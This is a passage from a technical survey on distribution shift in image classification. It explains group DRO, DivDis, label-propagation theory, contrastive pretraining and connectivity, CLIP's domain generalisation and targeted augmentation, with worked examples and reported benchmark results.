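Under the strong penalty, ERM trades away accuracy on the rare group, which makes up little of the average loss, whereas group DRO can't. With the best settings Sagawa and colleagues found for each method, accuracy on the worst group was 63.7% for ERM, 88.0% for equal group weights and 91.4% for group DRO. They chose those settings using a validation set with many more pictures from the rare groups, and a developer may not have such a set.

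### When they are absent

In *Diversify and Disambiguate*, Lee, Yao and Finn (2022) removed both rare groups from the training data. In this version, Waterbirds-CC (for "complete correlation"), the bird and the background predict the label equally well. The two missing groups make up half of the test data, so the unreachable mass is 0.5. For simplicity, we assume that all four groups are equally common in the target and that a rule gives each group a single label. Four rules then fit the source perfectly.

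| Rule for answering "waterbird" | Waterbird on land | Landbird on water | Target error |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bird is a waterbird | right | right | 0 |
| The background is water | wrong | wrong | 0.5 |
| Both | wrong | right | 0.25 |
| Either | right | wrong | 0.25 |

Reweighting cannot break this tie, because the training data contains no pictures of the missing groups to reweight. Group DRO takes the maximum loss over the two remaining groups, and all four rules have zero loss on both.

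In Lee and colleagues' experiments on Waterbirds-CC, ERM had a worst-group accuracy of 7.0%, so it mostly followed the background. Group DRO had a worst-group accuracy of 47.1%, compared with 50% for random guessing, and an average accuracy of 55.6%. If it had classified all the birds in the familiar groups correctly, its average would have been at least 73.5%, so it must have made many errors on those groups too.

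Yang and colleagues found the same contrast across a benchmark of twelve datasets. They kept a network's features and retrained its final classifier with balanced groups or, where the groups were unknown, balanced classes. Worst-group accuracy rose by an average of 8.1 points on datasets with a misleading cue and 11.9 points on datasets with rare classes, but fell by 0.4 points on datasets where an attribute was absent from training. On two of these datasets, three reweighting methods scored exactly the same as ERM. The methods had no group labels, so they weighted by class, and the classes were about equally common. Pretraining on larger and more varied image collections did raise worst-group accuracy, but it brings in outside data.

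### When a cue reverses

ERM can also fail on a target whose inputs are all reachable. Suppose the pictures are blurred, so the bird's apparent shape matches its type only 80% of the time. The background matches the type 95% of the time in the source but only 5% in the target. The two types are equally common, and shape and background are independent given the type. Every combination of shape and background then occurs in both domains, so the unreachable mass is 0.

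Take a picture with a waterbird shape on land. In the source, the probability that it shows a waterbird is

0.8 × 0.05 / (0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.95) = 0.17,

so ERM answers "landbird". In the target, the same calculation gives 0.99. ERM follows the background whenever the two cues conflict, and its error is 5% on the source and 95% on the target. The source data determine a label for every input, but the labelling rule changes between the domains, so covariate shift doesn't hold. More source data would only confirm the wrong labels. In the original Waterbirds the bird is plainly visible, so the correct label for a given picture stays the same.

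Reweighting by group works here because the source contains all four combinations of bird type and background. If each group has the same total weight, the background carries no information about the bird's type, so ERM selects a classifier that uses the bird's shape and has an error of 20% in both domains.

*GRIT*, by Bai, Currie and colleagues, uses pairs of pictures that differ in something irrelevant, such as one bird on two backgrounds. The method subtracts one picture's features from the other's and finds the directions in which these differences are largest. It then removes those directions from all the features before fitting a classifier. On a version of Waterbirds and on coloured digits, this raised the average accuracy on shifted data for all eight training methods tested, including ERM. Removing a cue can lower source accuracy, as in the blurred example, where it falls from 95%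 to 80%. The pairs can also help when groups are absent, since a linear classifier can't use the background once the features no longer encode it. Whoever collects the pairs must already know that the label depends on the bird rather than the background.

### DivDis: heads that have to differ

Lee and colleagues' method, DivDis, doesn't require anyone to know the misleading cue in advance. It trains one network with several final layers, called heads, each of which is a separate classifier. All heads must fit the labelled source data, but they must also give different answers on unlabelled target data. A few target labels then decide which head to keep. With fᵢ for head i and ŷᵢ for its predicted label on a target input, the training objective is

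Σᵢ CE(fᵢ) + λ₁ · Σᵢ≠ⱼ KL( p(ŷᵢ, ŷⱼ) ‖ p(ŷᵢ) · p(ŷⱼ) ) + λ₂ · Σᵢ KL( p(ŷᵢ) ‖ p(y) ).

CE is the cross-entropy on the source, a standard classification loss. KL measures how far one distribution is from another and is zero if they are equal. The middle term is the *mutual information* between two heads. It is zero when their labels are statistically independent, meaning that one head's label doesn't help to predict the other's. The last term keeps the proportions of each head's labels close to an expected mix p(y), usually the source's. Without it, a head might give almost the whole target the same label.

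If training only rewarded disagreement, one head could reverse the other's predictions on the target data while using the same features. Mutual information is as high for two heads that always disagree as for two that always agree.

On Waterbirds-CC with four equally common groups, the bird rule and the background rule are independent, so their mutual information is 0. Two copies of the bird rule have a mutual information of log 2, or 0.69. The "both" and "either" rules disagree with each other on exactly the same pictures as the bird and background rules do, but "both" labels a quarter of the target pictures as waterbirds and "either" labels three quarters. Their mutual information is 0.08, so the bird and background rules score better on the objective.

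Lee and colleagues first tested DivDis on points in a square. The source covers the upper left quadrant, with label 0, and the lower right quadrant, with label 1. The target covers the whole square, and the correct label is 1 in the right half. At first, both heads learn a boundary close to the diagonal. After about 100 training steps they separate, until one uses the horizontal coordinate and the other uses the vertical one. A perfectly diagonal boundary would classify 75% of the target correctly, a vertical boundary 100% and a horizontal one 50%. With 20 linear heads, the boundaries spread over the whole range that fits the source.

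To choose a head, DivDis ranks the target inputs by how much the heads disagree, asks for the labels of the top few, and keeps the head that gets most of them right. If one head follows the bird and the other the background, a single label from a missing group decides between them. Labels for randomly chosen inputs are less efficient. Lee and colleagues show that, with N heads, a sample of

m = 2 · log(2N / δ) / Δ²

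random labels finds the best head with probability at least 1 − δ, where Δ is the difference in error between the best head and the next. For two heads, Δ = 0.5 and δ = 0.05, that is 36 labels. Another option is for a person to look at which part of a source picture each head responds to, which requires no target labels at all.

### Results on fully correlated data

Lee and colleagues also removed the rare groups from other datasets. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, they chose one facial attribute to predict and a second that always accompanied it in training. In MultiNLI, the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and the misleading cue is a negation word. DivDis had two heads and used the original validation sets as unlabelled target data.

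| Data (misleading cue) | ERM | Group DRO | DivDis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of bird | 7.0% | 47.1% | 82.4% |
| Open mouth (lipstick) | 57.0% | 59.3% | 85.6% |
| Wavy hair (high cheekbones) | 71.9% | 83.7% | 67.1% |
| Sentence pairs (negation) | 22.8% | 39.8% | 71.5% |

The figures are worst-group accuracies. On wavy hair, DivDis did worse than ERM.

Lee and colleagues also compared DivDis with two fine-tuning methods on the birds and on the faces. One added labelled pictures from the missing groups to the ERM training set. The other trained with ERM and then refitted the last layer on a small set with equally many pictures from each group. DivDis with 4 labelled target pictures did better than either method with 128. However, only DivDis used the unlabelled target data, which gave it a large advantage. It then needs labels only to choose between two candidates, so a handful is enough.

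The diversity term matters as much as the final choice. When Lee and colleagues trained two networks independently and chose between them in the same way, worst-group accuracy on the birds was only 36.0%. Networks that differ only in their random seed seem to rely on the background too often for either to be a good choice.

The gain was smaller on a correlation that arose naturally. Many chest X-rays of patients with a collapsed lung show the drain used to treat it, so a classifier can learn to detect the drain. DivDis raised the AUC from 0.717 to 0.737 for patients without a drain and barely changed it for patients with one. AUC is the probability that the model ranks a random patient with the condition above a random patient without it.

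### Many ways to disagree

Even with unlimited unlabelled data, the DivDis objective doesn't determine the labels of the missing groups. Suppose again that the four groups are equally common, and that both heads label the seen groups correctly. Their mutual information is then zero exactly when they disagree on every picture from the missing groups and each labels half of those pictures waterbirds. Any even split meets this condition, such as one head labelling the brighter half waterbirds and the other the darker half. With ten such pictures, 126 pairs of heads meet the condition, and only one pair includes the bird rule. DivDis therefore again depends on inductive bias, because it works when the network learns to split the pictures by bird and background more easily than by anything else.

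Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023) prove a related result in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*. For n target inputs with two possible labels, there can be 2n − 1 classifiers such that any two agree on at most half of the inputs and none is right on more than half. Waterbirds-CC illustrates the case n = 2 if each missing group counts as one input. Any two of the "background", "both" and "either" rules agree on at most one of the two missing groups, and none of the rules gets both groups right.

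Their experiments support this. On Waterbirds-CC and a set of household objects, replacing the best combination of architecture and pretraining with the second best lowered performance by 10 to 20 points. With the second-best model, DivDis scored 49.4% on the worst group of birds using two heads and 48.4% using five. ImageNet accuracy did not predict which model would work best.

Accuracy also depends on what share of the unlabelled pictures comes from missing groups. Benoit and colleagues compared DivDis with D-BAT, a method that rewards disagreement on every unlabelled input. D-BAT works best when all the unlabelled pictures come from missing groups, because disagreeing on seen groups conflicts with the source labels. DivDis works best when half of them do, because two balanced independent heads agree half the time. On pictures that combined a digit with a vehicle, accuracy fell by up to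 30 points as the share moved away from a method's optimum. Both methods need some unlabelled pictures from the missing groups to do better than guessing.

The best mix also depends on the architecture. Benoit and colleagues kept the training data fixed and ran D-BAT with two sets of unlabelled pictures. On one set, a simple fully connected network reached 89.2% and a ResNet-18 reached 56.7%. On the other, the simple network reached 55.4% and the ResNet-18 reached 77.0%. A developer who chooses an architecture before collecting the unlabelled data therefore risks a poor match.

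*From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) points out that such methods also need a particular test distribution, which developers may not know in advance. It proposes learning more varied features from the training data alone, and reports success in a case where networks are strongly biased towards one simple feature. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) tests whether models can learn not to rely on misleading cues in general. As the share of pictures with such cues in the fine-tuning data rose, two vision-language models became more accurate on kinds of cue they had not seen, but less accurate on ordinary pictures. They may have learned new shortcuts during fine-tuning.

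### How labels spread to an unseen group

If a seen and an unseen group are similar enough, unlabelled data can be used to extend labels from the seen group to the unseen one without any target labels. *A Theory of Label Propagation for Subpopulation Shift* (Cai, Gao and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of poodles eating dog food in the source and labradors eating meat in the target. Small changes to the pictures may make some of the poodles and labradors look alike.

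The method starts with a *teacher*, a classifier trained on the source that may be completely wrong on the target. Let B(x) be the set of pictures that small changes to x can produce. The *consistency error* of a classifier g is the share of unlabelled pictures x, half from the source and half from the target, for which g labels some picture in B(x) differently from x. The method picks the classifier that agrees most with the teacher on the source, among those with a consistency error of at most μ. The correct labelling must also have a consistency error of at most μ.

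The theorem requires an *expansion* condition. Two pictures are neighbours if their sets B share at least one picture. The condition applies to a source group combined with its target counterpart, each given half the total weight. There must be a constant c greater than 1 such that, for any part of the combined group with at most half the total weight, the part and its neighbours together either have at least c times the part's weight or make up the whole group.

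Suppose c is 1.5 and a classifier calls the poodles dogs but the labradors cats. The labradors are half of the combined group, so poodles making up at least another quarter of its weight are neighbours of some labrador. A labrador and a neighbouring poodle can be changed into the same picture, and that picture's label must differ from the label of one of them. This is more inconsistency than a small μ allows. The classifier could avoid it by calling the poodles cats too, but then it would disagree with the teacher.

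The theorem bounds the target error by

max( (c + 1)/(c − 1), 3 ) · 8rμ / γ.

The teacher's margin, γ, is the smallest gap in any source group between the share of correct labels and the share of the most common wrong label. The ratio of a group's share of the target to its counterpart's share of the source is at most r. Because r compares groups rather than single pictures, it can be finite even if the source and target have no pictures in common. With c = 1.5, r = 1 and γ = 0.9, the bound is about 44μ, which limits the target error to 4.4% when μ is 0.001 but only to 44% when μ is 0.01. The bound is therefore useful only if small changes almost never turn one class into another, and it guarantees nothing on the eight-point ring, where one augmented copy in five changes class.

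In their experiments, Cai, Gao and colleagues used FixMatch, a practical method that trains a model to label unlabelled data consistently. On a dataset where source and target contain different subgroups of each class, it did more than 8% better than methods such as DANN, which make the features of the two domains indistinguishable.

A model can also rely on the wrong cue when it labels new data. In an experiment in *Combining Diverse Feature Priors* (2021), models learned to recognise blond hair from labelled faces that were all blonde women or non-blond men. In the unlabelled faces, hair colour and gender were independent. *Self-training*, in which a model learns from its own predictions on unlabelled data, barely improved a standard network. *Co-training* it with a second model that relied on shapes worked much better, because the second model's predictions on the unlabelled faces didn't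 follow gender. Both methods used the same unlabelled faces, so the improvement came from the second model's different bias.

### Linear transfer to related groups

The 2022 theorem by HaoChen and colleagues covers contrastive pretraining followed by a linear classifier, and it also applies to problems like the eight-point ring. Suppose the source contains Brittany dogs and Persian cats, and the target contains bulldogs and tabbies. The theorem compares the bulldogs' links to Brittanys with their links to Persians. According to HaoChen and colleagues, the label-propagation theory instead requires the bulldogs' links to Brittanys to exceed the links between Brittanys and Persians. This condition is harder to meet when the two domains look very different.

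The links can be weak. Let α be the largest share of any picture's links that lead outside its own group, and let ρ be the smallest share of any target picture's links that lead to its source counterpart. HaoChen and colleagues require ρ to be at least 8α², in addition to the factor of eight between right and wrong links. If α is 5%, a ρ of 2% is enough, provided no target picture has more than 0.25% of its links to the wrong source class.

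They tested this on Living-17 and Entity-30, in which the target contains unfamiliar subgroups of familiar classes. They pretrained on unlabelled pictures from both domains and compared ways of fitting the linear classifier. Logistic regression labelled 54.7% of the Living-17 target correctly. Using the average features of each source class as the classifier's weights raised this to 67.4%, and giving more importance to the directions in which the features vary most raised it to 72.0%. On Entity-30, the figures were 46.4%, 62.3% and 65.1%. The averaging classifier was less accurate than logistic regression on the source, so a developer who chose by source accuracy would have picked the worse classifier for the target.

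The condition is harder to meet on Waterbirds-CC. Waterbirds on land share their bird type with one source group, waterbirds on water, and their background with the other, landbirds on land. Their links to the first group must be much stronger than their links to the second, so augmentation has to hide or change the background far more often than the bird. A crop that keeps only the bird links them to waterbirds on water, but a crop that keeps only the forest links them to landbirds on land.

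## Photographs and sketches: measuring how well two domains are connected

All the augmentation probabilities were given for the eight-point ring, but nobody can list them for real images because augmentation almost never produces exactly the same picture twice. Shen and colleagues instead estimated how alike groups of images look after augmentation, and tested whether the estimates predict where contrastive pretraining works.

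### Reading overlap from a classifier's errors

Take all the images of one class in one domain, such as clock sketches, and a second group, such as clock photographs. Shen and colleagues train a network to tell augmented images of the two groups apart, and then test it on new augmented images. The more alike augmentation makes the groups, the more errors the network makes. Its error rate is their estimate of the *connectivity* between the groups. They average it over three kinds of pair:

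- Across-domain connectivity, α, is for the same class in different domains, such as clock sketches and clock photographs.
- Across-class connectivity, β, is for different classes in the same domain, such as clock sketches and butterfly sketches.
- Across-both connectivity, γ, is for different classes in different domains, such as clock sketches and butterfly photographs.

Their main condition, as on the ring, is that α and β both exceed γ. Images that share both class and domain must also have the strongest links.

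Under these conditions they prove that contrastive pretraining followed by a linear classifier works in a *stochastic block model*. In this model, chance decides whether two images are linked, with a probability that depends only on whether they share a class and a domain. With n images in each group, the bound on the target error shrinks in proportion to

1 / ( n · (min(α, β) − γ)² ),

leaving out factors for the number of classes and the weight penalty. Each target image has about αn direct links to source images of its own class. The model therefore has no remote points like 5 and 6 on the ring, which only a chain of links connects to the source.

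If two groups are equally common and their augmented images have densities p and q, the best possible classifier has an error rate of ½ ∫ min(p, q), which is half the overlap. This is 0 if the groups never overlap and 50% if they are indistinguishable. A trained classifier can't have a lower error than the best one, so twice its error is an upper limit on the overlap.

Shen and colleagues estimated connectivity on Living-17 and on a version of DomainNet with 40 classes and four domains: photographs, sketches, paintings and clipart. Most of their classifiers were ResNet-50 networks trained from scratch. For DomainNet they also fine-tuned CLIP, a model already trained to match images with captions from the web.

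| Data and classifier | Across domain (α) | Across class (β) | Across both (γ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Living-17, from scratch | 36.6% | 21.4% | 19.6% |
| DomainNet, from scratch | 27.4% | 32.9% | 25.1% |
| DomainNet, fine-tuned CLIP | 4.6% | 1.4% | 0.5% |

The condition holds in every row, but the numbers depend heavily on the classifier. Each network trained from scratch had only two groups of images to learn from, so some of its errors reflect a lack of training rather than overlap. On DomainNet, using CLIP instead lowers the upper limit on across-domain overlap from about 55% to 9%, raises the ratio α/γ from 1.09 to about 8.5, and reverses the order of α and β. Shen and colleagues therefore treat the estimates as relative.

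Photographs and paintings are also an exception that the averages don't show. For this pair, the networks trained from scratch had an across-both error of 28.1%, which is higher than their across-class error of 24.5% on photographs. The pair meets the condition only because the across-class error on paintings, 33.7%, raises the average.

### Accuracy on four benchmarks

Shen and colleagues then compared contrastive pretraining with ERM, DANN and SENTRY, a self-training method. All the methods except ERM received unlabelled target images. They tested the methods on Living-17, Entity-30, DomainNet, and a transfer from STL-10 to CIFAR-10, two sets of small images that share nine classes. For DomainNet, they averaged the results over the 12 source-target pairs.

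| Target accuracy with strong augmentation | ERM | DANN | SENTRY | Contrastive pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DomainNet | 37.7% | 45.8% | 25.8% | 44.9% |
| Living-17 | 63.3% | 71.3% | 74.5% | 75.1% |
| Entity-30 | 52.5% | 57.5% | 58.9% | 62.0% |
| STL-10 to CIFAR-10 | 57.4% | 55.2% | 43.7% | 75.4% |

Pretraining beat ERM everywhere and roughly matched or beat the other methods. Shen and colleagues chose the other methods' settings by accuracy on the target test set, which gave those methods an advantage. But SENTRY was trained for too long. Stopping it where source accuracy peaked raised its accuracy to 79.2% on Living-17 and 63.5% on Entity-30, both higher than pretraining.

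Pretraining and DANN nearly tied on DomainNet overall, but they differed widely on individual targets. When the target was photographs, pretraining averaged 59.9% over the three possible sources and DANN 46.2%. When the target was sketches, pretraining averaged 39.2% and DANN 48.3%. Connectivity can't explain this by itself, because the overlap between sketches and photographs is the same whichever one is labelled.

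Pretraining on unlabelled images from all four DomainNet domains at once raised average accuracy to 51.7% and clipart-to-painting accuracy from 25.1% to 41.7%. The domains other than the source and target may connect the two indirectly, as the pairs {3,4} and {7,8} do on the ring, but this run also had more data.

The learned features resemble those on the ring, where class and position lay along separate coordinates. A linear classifier could tell two DomainNet domains apart with an error of about 8%, against 14% for DANN's features, so the pretrained features still contained information about the domain. Shen and colleagues also measured the cosine similarity between the directions that linear classifiers used, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. For the same class in source and target, it was 0.40 on Living-17 and 0.19 on DomainNet. Between class and domain it was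 below 0.02, which is typical of two random directions in a space with 2,048 dimensions, the number of features in a ResNet-50.

### Predicting accuracy from connectivity

If the theory is right, pairs of domains with higher connectivity ratios should transfer better. Shen and colleagues fitted the formula

accuracy ≈ (α/γ)^w₁ · (β/γ)^w₂

to the 12 DomainNet results. Some targets are harder than others, so they fitted it to the gain over the worst source for the same target rather than to the accuracy itself. The best weights were w₁ = 14.9 and w₂ = 2.7, with an R² of 0.78, which means that the formula accounts for 78% of the variation. Two other contrastive methods gave 0.79 and 0.60. For DANN and SENTRY the average was only 0.21, so connectivity predicts more than how easy a pair of domains is for any method.

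The fit is still weak evidence for the exact formula. Shen and colleagues fitted two weights to 12 results and held none back for testing. The 12 results also rest on only six estimates of α and six of γ, one for each unordered pair of domains. With an exponent of 14.9, a 1% error in α/γ changes the prediction by about 16%. For the networks trained from scratch, α/γ ranged only from 1.04 to 1.20.

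Shen and colleagues tested the role of across-domain links more directly by pruning the pretraining data. For each of the 17 classes in Living-17, they trained a classifier to tell source images from target images, and they kept the four classes in which it was more than 70% accurate. They then pretrained on subsets of the images in those classes, chosen either at random or by how obvious each image's domain was. The images whose domain was most obvious should contribute least to across-domain connectivity. At all five subset sizes, pretraining on these images led to lower target accuracy than pretraining on random subsets or on the images whose domain was least obvious, with drops of 4% to 16%.

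This suggests that the images bridging the domains play a causal role, because the number of images stayed the same. Images with an obvious domain may also differ in other ways, such as having less varied backgrounds, so the experiment doesn't show that the missing links between domains were the only cause.

### Why the experiments do not isolate unreachable inputs

Connectivity is an average over whole groups, so it doesn't show whether some photographs have no direct link to the source. If half of the clock photographs overlap strongly with clock sketches and the other half don't overlap at all, the average can be the same as if they all overlapped moderately.

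The estimate also augments both groups, but only augmentations of labelled source images count towards reachability. α can therefore be high even when the unreachable mass is 1, if augmentation makes photographs look like sketches but not the reverse.

The accuracy figures also don't separate errors caused by unreachable inputs from errors with other causes. Strong augmentation raised ERM's accuracy from 26.7% to 37.7% on DomainNet but left it almost unchanged on Entity-30. The rise on DomainNet could come from a larger reachable set or from less overfitting to the source images.

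Shen and colleagues also varied the pretraining data on Living-17. Pretraining on source images alone gave a target accuracy of 62.7%, slightly below ERM's 63.3%. Pretraining on target images alone gave 70.4%, and pretraining on both gave 75.1%. The gain therefore came from the unlabelled target images rather than the contrastive objective itself, as the ring predicts. Shen and colleagues don't report separate scores for reachable and unreachable inputs, which would be needed to isolate the unreachable ones.

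### Adding self-training

After contrastive pretraining, the final classifier still learns only from source labels. In *Complementary Benefits of Contrastive Learning and Self-Training Under Distribution Shift*, Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2023) used the unlabelled target images again, to self-train the pretrained classifier.

Across eight shifts, average target accuracy was 48.9% for ERM, 57.0% for self-training alone, 62.4% for contrastive pretraining alone and 67.6% for the two combined. The networks were trained from scratch, and their settings were chosen by source accuracy, without target labels. When labelled and unlabelled images came from the same distribution, adding self-training to pretraining raised the average only from 79.3% to 80.1%.

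To explain the difference, Garg and colleagues analyse a simple model with two groups of features. One predicts the label in both domains. The other predicts it perfectly in the source but is random noise in the target, so the source contains no examples that would expose it, as with the backgrounds in Waterbirds-CC. Their argument has three steps:

1. Pretraining on both domains makes the reliable feature stronger relative to the unreliable one, but keeps some of each.
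2. A classifier trained on source labels still puts some weight on the unreliable feature. It is nevertheless right often enough on the target to give self-training a good start.
3. Self-training then takes place on target inputs, where the unreliable feature no longer goes with the label, and the classifier loses its reliance on it.

Measurements on real images agreed with this account. Pretraining mainly raised the accuracy of the best possible linear classifier on the target, while self-training mainly brought the source-trained classifier closer to that limit. But step 2 matters because, if the first classifier had swapped the classes in part of the target, nothing in its labels would have led self-training to correct the error.

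### Contrastive learning without target images

In *domain generalisation*, the learner receives labels from several source domains but no target images. Zhu, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Generalization*, collect several studies in which more elaborate methods barely improved on ERM over the pooled sources. They attribute this to image benchmarks in which a single classifier suits all the domains. ERM can succeed only if such a classifier exists, but the source labels may not be enough to identify it.

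Contrastive learning can worsen generalisation to an unseen domain. In *Connecting Domains and Contrasting Samples*, Wei, Chen and colleagues (2025) attribute this to poor connections within classes. They construct an encoder that maps inputs to points on a circle. It reaches the lowest possible contrastive loss in the source domain by placing the two classes on opposite arcs, but it swaps those arcs in the unseen domain, so a classifier trained on the source gets every input there wrong. With stronger augmentation that connects the domains, accuracy in their example rises from 0% to 100%.

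They also ran experiments on OfficeHome, which has pictures of everyday objects in four styles. They started from a network pretrained on ImageNet, trained it on three styles and tested it on the fourth.

| Training on OfficeHome | Accuracy on the unseen style |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 70.6% |
| With an ordinary contrastive loss | 68.9% |
| With stronger augmentation and pairs of same-class images from different styles | 71.8% |
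| With two terms that tie the features to those of the pretrained network | 73.1% |
| With all of these additions except the ordinary contrastive loss | 73.5% |

Connecting the source styles to one another helped, but most of the improvement came from keeping the model close to the pretrained network. Wei and colleagues found that the pretrained network's features already placed images of the same class near one another across seen and unseen styles, and that ordinary fine-tuning moved them apart. The connection to the unseen style came largely from pretraining on ImageNet. Pretraining on a larger and more varied collection might leave hardly any domain unconnected.

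### What web-scale pretraining adds

CLIP was trained with a contrastive loss on hundreds of millions of captioned images. Each positive pair is an image and its caption, rather than two augmentations of one image. If a sketch is captioned "drawing of a clock", the caption acts much like a label. The pretraining objective can therefore include terms for sketches even when the fine-tuning data contain only photographs.

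*Connect Later* (Qu and Xie, 2024) measured how much pretraining helps with wildlife cameras. The model has to recognise 182 species in pictures from 48 cameras that supplied no training labels. The score is macro F1, which combines precision and recall for each species and averages over species, so rare animals count as much as common ones. A large vision transformer (ViT-L) scored 7.8 on these cameras when trained from scratch and 42.8 with CLIP's pretraining.

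Coverage of new places explains only part of the improvement, because the score on familiar cameras also rose, from 22.6 to 55.3. The gap between familiar and unseen cameras barely narrowed, from 14.8 to 12.5 points, although the unseen score rose from 35% to 77% of the familiar score. The starting score on unseen cameras was also unusually low. Qu and Xie got 30.4 on them with a smaller network trained from scratch, 12 points below CLIP.

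It is also unclear whether such a camera is new to CLIP in the relevant sense. Work on domain generalisation often calls any domain "unseen" if it is absent from the fine-tuning data. *SHED* (2026), for instance, fine-tunes CLIP on several source domains and tests it on one "not observed during training", but the web images that CLIP had already learned from may include that domain.

### Removing the sketches from the web

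To test how well CLIP handles an unseen style, researchers have to remove that style from its pretraining data. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, did this for renditions, meaning sketches, paintings, clipart and similar images with simplified textures. They labelled 19,000 web images by hand and used them to build classifiers that separate photographs from renditions. At least 7.9% of a collection of 200 million web images were renditions, compared with at least 0.4% of ImageNet.

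They then trained CLIP from scratch on several sets of 57 million images and tested it on standard benchmarks from which they had removed images of the wrong style.

| Training set | Accuracy on photographs | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| 13 million photographs replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| 16 million photographs replaced by renditions | 38.6% | 42.1% |
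| Random web images | 37.0% | 39.6% |

Removing the renditions cut accuracy on renditions by more than half and left accuracy on photographs intact. Increasing the training set from 4 to 57 million images did not close the gap. Across that range, the model trained only on photographs consistently reached about 40% of the ordinary model's accuracy on most sets of renditions. CLIP's full training set is several times larger, so applying this result to it is a plausible extrapolation.

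This result corrects an earlier one. In 2023, Mayilvahanan and co-authors removed web images that closely resembled the test images, and CLIP still did well. But at least 6.4% of the remaining images were renditions. They had removed near-copies of the test sketches but left millions of other sketches, which still connected the domain to its captions.

Guessing among hundreds of classes would give an accuracy of less than 1%, so the 17.8% shows that some of what a model learns from photographs carries over to renditions, even though cropping a photograph doesn't produce a sketch. As in the three-voter example, the labels of unreachable inputs depend on inductive bias, and here a fair number of them are correct. Some of this accuracy may come from renditions that the classifier mistook for photographs. Its precision on photographs was about 98%, so roughly a million of the 57 million images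 may not have been photographs.

Mayilvahanan and colleagues also found that a model trained on more photographs needed far fewer additional renditions to reach the same accuracy on renditions. A developer who can obtain a few labelled examples from the target therefore has good reason to start from broad pretraining, even if the pretraining data lacks the target domain.

### Images that pretraining has learned well or badly

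Including a kind of image in the pretraining data doesn't ensure that the model learns it. Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2024), in *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, compared two ways to predict whether a fine-tuned CLIP model will label a target image correctly. The image's similarity to its nearest neighbour among 400 million pretraining images was a weak predictor. A much better one was *alignment*, the similarity before fine-tuning between CLIP's features for the image and its features for a text that names the correct class, such as "a photo of a dog". Accuracy could be close to zero at low alignment and was almost perfect at high alignment.

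Teterwak and colleagues used alignment to split five benchmarks into images "in pretraining" and "out of pretraining". These names are misleading, because the split doesn't depend on whether anything similar was in the pretraining data. An image can have low alignment because the object is small or because something else dominates the scene. For example, they found that many of the poorly aligned pictures of cars mainly showed historical buildings.

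| Average accuracy on the target | High alignment | Low alignment |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP without fine-tuning | 79.0% | 48.1% |
| ERM on the source domains | 71.1% | 47.0% |
| Best domain-generalisation method | 84.7% | 57.2% |
| Fine-tuning that included target labels | 91.0% | 75.8% |

Even with target labels, accuracy is 15 points lower on the poorly aligned images, so they are partly harder to classify. But the best method's shortfall against accuracy with target labels also grows, from 6.3 points on well-aligned images to 18.6 on poorly aligned ones. Much of this shortfall comes from TerraIncognita, a set of wildlife-camera pictures, without which the figures are 0.4 and 8.7 points. So on the other four benchmarks, source labels are almost as good as target labels for images that CLIP already places near the right word, and clearly worse for the rest.

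ERM on the source domains lowered accuracy on the well-aligned images from 79.0% to 71.1%. Fine-tuning can therefore undo some of what the model learned about the target in pretraining, because the source loss doesn't penalise changes in predictions on target data. Most of the better methods keep the model close to its pretrained state or average its weights during training.

### Familiar data or real transfer

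A model may do well on a new domain because its pretraining included similar data, and this familiarity is hard to tell apart from transfer when nobody can retrain the model without that data. *Not all generalisation failures can be bought back* (2026) reports an example from models that predict emotional responses to sound. One pretrained model, CLAP, transferred better than the others between music and environmental sounds, but its pretraining data included Freesound, the archive that the environmental test sounds came from. CLAP's advantage appeared only in comparisons that involved the environmental sounds. From one music collection to another, it scored 0.620 and a rival model scored 0.619. Without a second collection of environmental sounds, the study couldn't test whether familiarity explained the advantage, so it doesn't count CLAP as evidence for or against transfer between domains.

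Specialised images are a cleaner test because the web probably has few with useful captions. *MicroCLIP* (2026) compares general-purpose models with one pretrained on microscope images and their descriptions.

| Shift in the microscope images | Best general-purpose model | MicroCLIP |
|---|---|---|
| New combinations of cell structure and cell line | 5.1% | 67.7% |
| New cell lines | 7.6% | 34.1% |
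| New sets of structures | 2.5% | 46.1% |
| Images from another source | 22.5% | 36.5% |

Some of the difference may come from vocabulary, since the names of cell structures may be rare in a general-purpose model's training data. Pretraining in the relevant field didn't remove the effect of the shift. MicroCLIP's accuracy was 98.5% on images like those in its training data, but it fell by about 31 points when familiar structures and cell lines appeared in new combinations, and by 64 points when the cell line was new.

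## Wildlife cameras, hospital slides and telescopes: augmentations designed for the shift

Pretraining usually relies on generic augmentations such as crops, which may connect two domains poorly or connect the wrong classes. A *targeted augmentation* uses knowledge of how source and target differ. For example, if two hospitals stain tissue in different shades, the augmentation can vary the shades in the training images. Qu and Xie's method, Connect Later, pretrains on unlabelled data with generic augmentations, then fine-tunes on labelled source data with a targeted one.

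### A ring with crossed links

Qu and Xie motivate the method with a variant of the eight-point ring. Points 1 and 2 are still the labelled source, and odd and even numbers are still the classes, but each source point is now linked more strongly to target points of the other class. With the probabilities used earlier, augmentation turns point 1 into each of 4 and 8 with probability 0.2, and into each of 3 and 7 with probability 0.05. For point 2, the two probabilities are swapped. The links among the six target points stay the same.

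This is the original ring with the names 1 and 2 exchanged. Pretraining uses no labels, so it finds the same two groups as before, except that they are now {2, 3, 5, 7} and {1, 4, 6, 8}. It groups the target points correctly, but a classifier that learns from the source that 1 is odd extends this label to 4, 6 and 8 and gets every target point wrong.

The targeted augmentation turns 1 into 3 and 2 into 4. ERM then labels 3 and 4 correctly, but its objective has no terms for the other four target points, so a minimiser can have a target error of 2/3.

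In Connect Later, the classifier learns from the pretrained features of 3 and 4. As on the original ring, it puts its weight on the feature that separates the two groups, so it labels all six target points correctly.

| Method | Points 3 and 4 | Points 5 and 6 | Points 7 and 8 | Target error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM, generic augmentation | wrong | any | wrong | 2/3 to 1 |
| Pretraining alone | wrong | wrong | wrong | 1 |
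| ERM, targeted augmentation | right | any | any | 0 to 2/3 |
| Both | right | right | right | 0 |

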